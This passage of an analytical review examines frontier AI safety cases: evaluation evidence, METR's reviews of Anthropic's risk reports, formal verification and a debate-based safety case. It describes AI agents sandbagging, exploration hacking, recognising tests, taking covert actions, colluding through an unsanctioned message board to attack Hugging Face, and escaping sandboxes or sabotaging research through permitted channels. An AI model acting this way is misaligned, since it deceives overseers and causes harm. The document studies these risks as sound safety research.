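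Further evidence is most useful when it does not depend on the model trying its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide certain skills unless the request contained a password. A small amount of further training on good examples often restored these skills without the password. A developer could use such training to check for sandbagging, and this check would fail for different reasons from an ordinary evaluation. The experiment doesn't show that the check would work on a model that itself planned to hide its skills and tried to resist the training.

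Even repeated runs of one evaluation may not be independent. In August 2026, METR reported on a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Counting the agents as 1,200 independent tests would overstate the evidence, because they influenced one another.

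### Putting a number on confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how confident a reader should be in the top claim of such a case. They applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability argument, which required a probability for each claim at the bottom of the diagram, such as the claim that the proxy tasks are adequate.

To make these judgements easier to reproduce, they used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. Their experts were all language models, which makes the procedure easy to repeat and leaves a written reason for every figure. But agreement among the models shows only that they reason alike. They share much of their training data, so they may make the same mistake about how well a set of hacking tasks represents real attacks. Even if ten of them settle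 on figures between 88% and 92%, the true probability may be far from 90%. Checking their accuracy would require many claims whose truth later became known. Graydon and Holloway asked for this kind of evidence, but nobody has it for safety arguments.

Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, and thought much of the benefit of trying was that it improved the case. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and the numbers are accurate enough for that purpose. Suppose the argument needs two claims, one held with 70% confidence and the other with 97%. Raising the weaker one to 85% would increase their product from 68% to 82%, while raising the stronger one to 99% would increase it only to 69%. The weaker claim would still come first if both figures were several points too high.

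These numbers cannot justify releasing a model. Even if an overall confidence of 95% were accurate, about one in 20 such claims would be false, and developers release new models several times a year. That error rate might be acceptable for a claim about minor harms, but not for one about thousands of deaths.

### The critique from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared these proposals with established safety engineering practice. They mainly argue that safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. In their reading, developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they could not find anything wrong with it. By contrast, aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and the tests before release are only one step. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with identifying hazards and continues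 until the system goes out of use.

They also object to how researchers have used the older literature. In the cyber inability template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected the idea, and the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases. Definitions of harm vary too. A definition that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths leaves out lesser harms, such as a chatbot worsening a user's mental health through flattery, and makes it unclear when a known fault becomes a hazard.

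Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a GSN diagram whose top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument splits this goal between two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The other is that the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each event, separate goals cover controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The evidence comes from published research on methods such as removing dangerous material from training data, automated auditing, and filters that block harmful requests.

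The layout has an advantage over an argument that contains only test results, because a reader can see whether the developer did anything about a hazard before testing for it. However, the evidence comes from studies of various models, so the example does not show that any one system is safe. It covers only two of many hazards, and its top goal is absolute although the evidence beneath it is statistical. Feakins and colleagues illustrate risk reduction with the fall in covert actions that Schoen and colleagues measured, and treat the remaining covert actions as a residual risk that the developer may accept. At a million comparable tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 covert actions, and the measured rate may be too low because the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

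They recommend using the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable to decide when a remaining risk is acceptable. Under this principle, a company can stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. No cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the principle doesn't obviously give a point at which a company could stop reducing that risk.

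A defender of the test-based approach could also question the comparison with engines. An engineer can calculate how thickening a turbine blade will affect its strength, but a developer who removes documents about pathogens from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can still do. The development records then support the case mainly through the same evaluations. Feakins and colleagues have a stronger argument when a development decision preserves the ability to check the model, such as a decision to avoid designs that hide its reasoning from human readers.

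Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the whole approach a year earlier in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his objection applies to the more limited version that AI researchers have adopted. This answers only part of his objection. His worry resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias, which affected the Nimrod team even though they were following an established safety case process. Anthropic's risk reports go some way towards Greenblatt's proposal, since they can conclude that risk has increased, as the August 2026 report did, but the company still writes them about its own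 products.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its reviews are the best available test of how such a case holds up under criticism. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also found several weak sub-claims and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That period of use is a service record, like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. It is good evidence against frequent and obvious failures, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that a model would try to conceal.

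Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and again agreed with the conclusion as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

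Their agreement therefore depends on the part of the case that goes out of date fastest. Each new model is likely to be more capable, and METR had already been unable to find the limits of Mythos 5 in its own tests in June.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This may be the most serious criticism, because a "low" rating is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have received a different one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method rates a low-risk model "low" 95% of the time. If the method would rate a high-risk model "low" only 5% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the reader's estimate to 0.6%. If it would rate a high-risk model "low" 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to 6.6%.

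Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither. The independent leg of a British nuclear safety case requires much more than a review of this kind.

METR (2026) said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had more access for the August edition, including a private version and extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, defined as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI sped it up. Anthropic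 had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached this threshold.

Readers outside METR and Anthropic cannot fully check who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

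## Proposals to use proof in frontier AI safety cases

Anthropic and METR can interpret much the same evidence differently. Some researchers would prefer to base the safety of powerful AI on mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable system.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

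Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some bound. Without a world model, engineers could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain phrase, but not that its advice never injures anyone.

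Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one that engineers have proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Verifiers have 11 levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. One of those three requires no proof and instead samples the system's possible inputs, with a formula for how much remains uncovered.

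Any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Keeping it at 99% for 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. To support that figure by the zero-failure bound, engineers would need to compare about 3 million of the model's predictions with reality and find no errors.

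The proposal therefore moves much of the testing from the AI system to the world model. Even an AI system that recognises tests cannot distort a comparison between a model of the power grid and the grid itself. But the comparisons have to be made in situations like those the system will create. A system that searches for plans with good predicted results will tend to find cases where the predictions are too optimistic, so a check based on ordinary operation may understate the error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models, and points to methods that measure the error in the simplified version used for proofs.

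People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover every possibility. Suppose the shuttle's engineers assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 5 metres per second. The shuttle takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 6 metres per second, and the pedestrian could cover 12.5 metres in that time. The shuttle would therefore have to slow down for almost anyone near its route. A narrower list would let it drive normally, but the engineers would then need evidence that people do only what is on the list.

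Writing the specification is also difficult, because whether a chatbot's advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a system that strongly optimises for it may satisfy it while still causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to write and criticise specifications.

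### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that adequate world models are possible. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

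In a comment on Dickson's post, one advocate agreed with most of his specific points but argued that the slow adoption of formal methods so far is weak evidence about the next decade, because attackers will become more powerful and AI will become much better at mathematics.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argued that every other safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argued that an AI system can reliably carry out a dangerous plan only if accurate prediction is possible, so if AI can become that dangerous, people should be able to build good enough world models.

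This last argument has a gap. An attacker has to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it when something goes wrong, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do. Including uncertainty in the model helps only if its builders know where it is weak. The designers of the A330's flight control computers, for example, had not considered the pattern of data spikes that led to the Learmonth accident.

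### ARIA's programme and verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine research teams would work on methods for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

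The programme has changed since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The new director, Ammann, added in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

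These changes are little evidence of whether a gatekeeper would work, because ARIA changed course before anyone had demonstrated one. The programme has produced theory and models of possible applications. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on probability, specification languages and certificates, including a project led by Radu Calinescu, who also worked on DeepDECS.

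The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on open-source proof tools and cybersecurity. Each team that builds security software gets £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams must use AI to produce machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers. A separate red team then attacks each system in eight-week cycles. This combination of proof and testing is sensible because the red team can look for attacks that the assumptions leave out. As of mid-November 2026, ARIA had not announced the successful teams, so the approach had no results yet.

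An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides some evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann reports that its proved components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. For a frontier model, engineers could prove properties of the login system, the firewall or the sandbox that isolates the model from the internet.

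A proof about a sandbox covers only harm that requires escape. Suppose an AI research agent tries to cause harm either by breaking out or by writing false research papers, and nine in ten attempts are false papers. A perfect sandbox would stop only the other tenth, because the papers leave through a permitted channel. The proof also has to cover the configuration in use. A verified sandbox with the wrong settings could still give a model internet access, as happened in the Claude hacking incidents. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have also defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware.

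Proposed uses of proof also include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof could show that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, but not that all other sequences are harmless. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that a full biological guarantee would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software but says it cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because a world that used verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

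### Proofs about small language models

Other researchers try to prove things about the model itself, starting with mechanistic interpretability, which seeks to identify the algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network learned to attend most to the largest number and copy it.

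Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to write shorter proofs. By dividing the calculation into separate paths and checking a much smaller set of simplified inputs, they guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy with about 34 million operations. An even shorter proof took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70%.

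The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A trained network contains many small numbers that look like noise. In practice they mostly have little effect, but if nobody knows how they combine, the proof must allow for the worst possible combination. In a network with many components, this worst case can grow until the guarantee rules nothing out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge how good an explanation is, a more modest use than certifying a model.

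These proofs have an unusual advantage in an assurance case because they establish a success rate directly, so an assessor does not need a probability of perfection to derive one. But the rate applies to a stated distribution of inputs, in this case numbers chosen uniformly at random. For a frontier model, that distribution would have to be the operational profile of its customers' requests, which nobody can write down.

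More recent work has reached larger models by proving less about them.

| Study | Network | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, about 8,300 parameters | Accuracy at finding the largest of four numbers |
| Somani, small model | About 8,000 parameters | Choice of closing quotation mark or bracket, for 128 inputs each |
| Somani, large model | A modified model on the scale of GPT-2 small | Choice of closing quotation mark, for 1,280 prompts |
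| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium, 124 million and 355 million parameters | Behaviour close to individual inputs |

GPT-2 is a language model from 2019, far smaller than frontier models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a small circuit in a modified GPT-2, not in the ordinary model. He changed the architecture and replaced part of the network with a short program, which the circuit ran through. The proof took about a minute. A circuit that exactly reproduced the model's choice of closing bracket needed all 144 of its attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, so there was no smaller exact circuit to verify. Somani concludes that at this scale engineers have to build something they can verify.

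In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with existing GPT-2 models and certified 41.1% of cases for the larger one. A search for counterexamples suggested that the property might hold in up to 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes. For results that span several layers, they estimated one error term by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples, but sampling can miss the largest error, so these certificates combine a proof with a measurement. The certificates also allow only tiny changes, typically 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token change (a token is a word or part of a word), so a certificate of that size covers no other sentence.

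### A safety case based on debate

A developer could prove something about how it trains a network rather than about the finished network. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines theorems about a training method with measurements and limits on how the company uses the model. This safety case begins with training, whereas Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier safety cases for beginning only after development.

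The sketch is about an AI agent that might sabotage the AI research it does for the company that built it. The agent runs in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

During training, two AI players debate whether an answer is right. In the version that Buhl and colleagues prefer, one player breaks the answer into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The debate follows a single line of disagreement until it reaches a claim simple enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to judge. The players' rewards depend on the outcome, which should make honesty the best strategy, where honesty means giving correct answers.

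Earlier theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Under those assumptions, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions are exponentially long. Real models have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues believe that their preferred protocol makes this a losing strategy, but its proof was still unpublished when they wrote.

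Even with that proof, the theorem would apply to the game and not to the trained network. The developer would also have to show that training had brought the players close to equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy. A model might prevent this through exploration hacking, in which it avoids certain successful strategies so that training never reinforces them.

| Step in the argument | Status | Support in the sketch |
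|---|---|---|
| Players with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium | To be proved | A theorem about the protocol |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as considering every argument | To be proved | A theorem that rules out obfuscated arguments |
| Training has levelled off | Measured | Rewards have stopped rising, and outputs look reasonable |
| The model has not avoided better strategies | Open | No reliable method yet |
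| Judges are right often enough | Partly measured | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Small errors in the probabilities do not change the result | Assumed | None yet |
| Errors stay rare in use | Argued from the design | Continued training while the agent works |
| Sabotage requires many bad actions | Judged | Experts' analysis of possible attacks |

In experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had no such advantage.

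If all these steps hold, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases after training. While the agent is in use, the developer puts every action to debate and retrains the model every *k* steps. Compared with a perfectly honest system, the total loss is then at most of the order of

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause and *T* is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions double the first term and quadruple the second, so over a long period the errors left after training matter most. The bound is useful only where ρ is small, and Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails where a few mistakes could be catastrophic.

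The developer cannot measure the error rate by counting wrong answers on randomly drawn tasks, as the shuttle's engineers can count missed obstacles. The hardest tasks have no test oracle, because nobody can tell which answers are wrong. In the sketch, the developer accepts the final paper only if it passes several separate debates. This repetition reduces random errors, but a paper that exploits a consistent bias in the judges would pass every time.

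A low average error rate also may not establish safety, because errors can cluster in a few runs. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the expected number of bad actions per run, which is 10 and looks safe because it is well below 50. But the average would also be 10 if the agent took 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. Unless the developer can limit how errors cluster, ensuring that sabotage occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000 requires an error rate below one in 200,000 actions.

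The four main claims are that training succeeded, that the game rewards honesty, that errors stay rare in use and that rare errors are tolerable. The case needs all four, so if a developer were 90% confident in each, assuming the earlier ones hold, overall confidence would be about 66%. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They suggest adding independent arguments, such as ones based on tests of the model's behaviour. A model that could hide its intentions might defeat both those tests and the checks for exploration hacking at once.

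### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems in 2026. Skilled labour has long been a large part of the cost of formal verification, and Ammann notes that the effort has grown quickly with system size. As AI lowers that cost, engineers can extend proofs to the kind of code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and repeat the proofs after every update. They don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof if a small, reliable program checks it.

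Some proofs about neural controllers should also become easier. An AI can search for a certificate, such as a function that stays positive as long as a vehicle keeps a safe distance. Such a function may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to check. But no prover can prove a false claim, and many of the claims in the 2026 verification competition were false.

An example in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of this approach, shows that even proofs that are easy to produce need an agreed statement of what to prove. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. A formal proof then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. It works because everyone agrees on what addition is, just as mathematicians agree on the statement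 of a theorem before proving it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a chatbot to do no harm.

Making proofs easier to produce may even make a bad specification more dangerous. An AI system rewarded for finishing proofs could write a shuttle monitor that always brakes, or exploit a contradiction in the assumptions that a human would never have noticed. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. But the checker does not check whether the specification is right, so mistaken requirements remain part of Littlewood and Rushby's common doubt *C*. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them. AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results, but people still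 have to decide which result they want.

*Provably Safe AI* proposes that the law forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids the sale of drugs without them. Drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which are a form of sampling. The comparison therefore supports asking AI developers for numbers, but it does not show that proofs can provide them.
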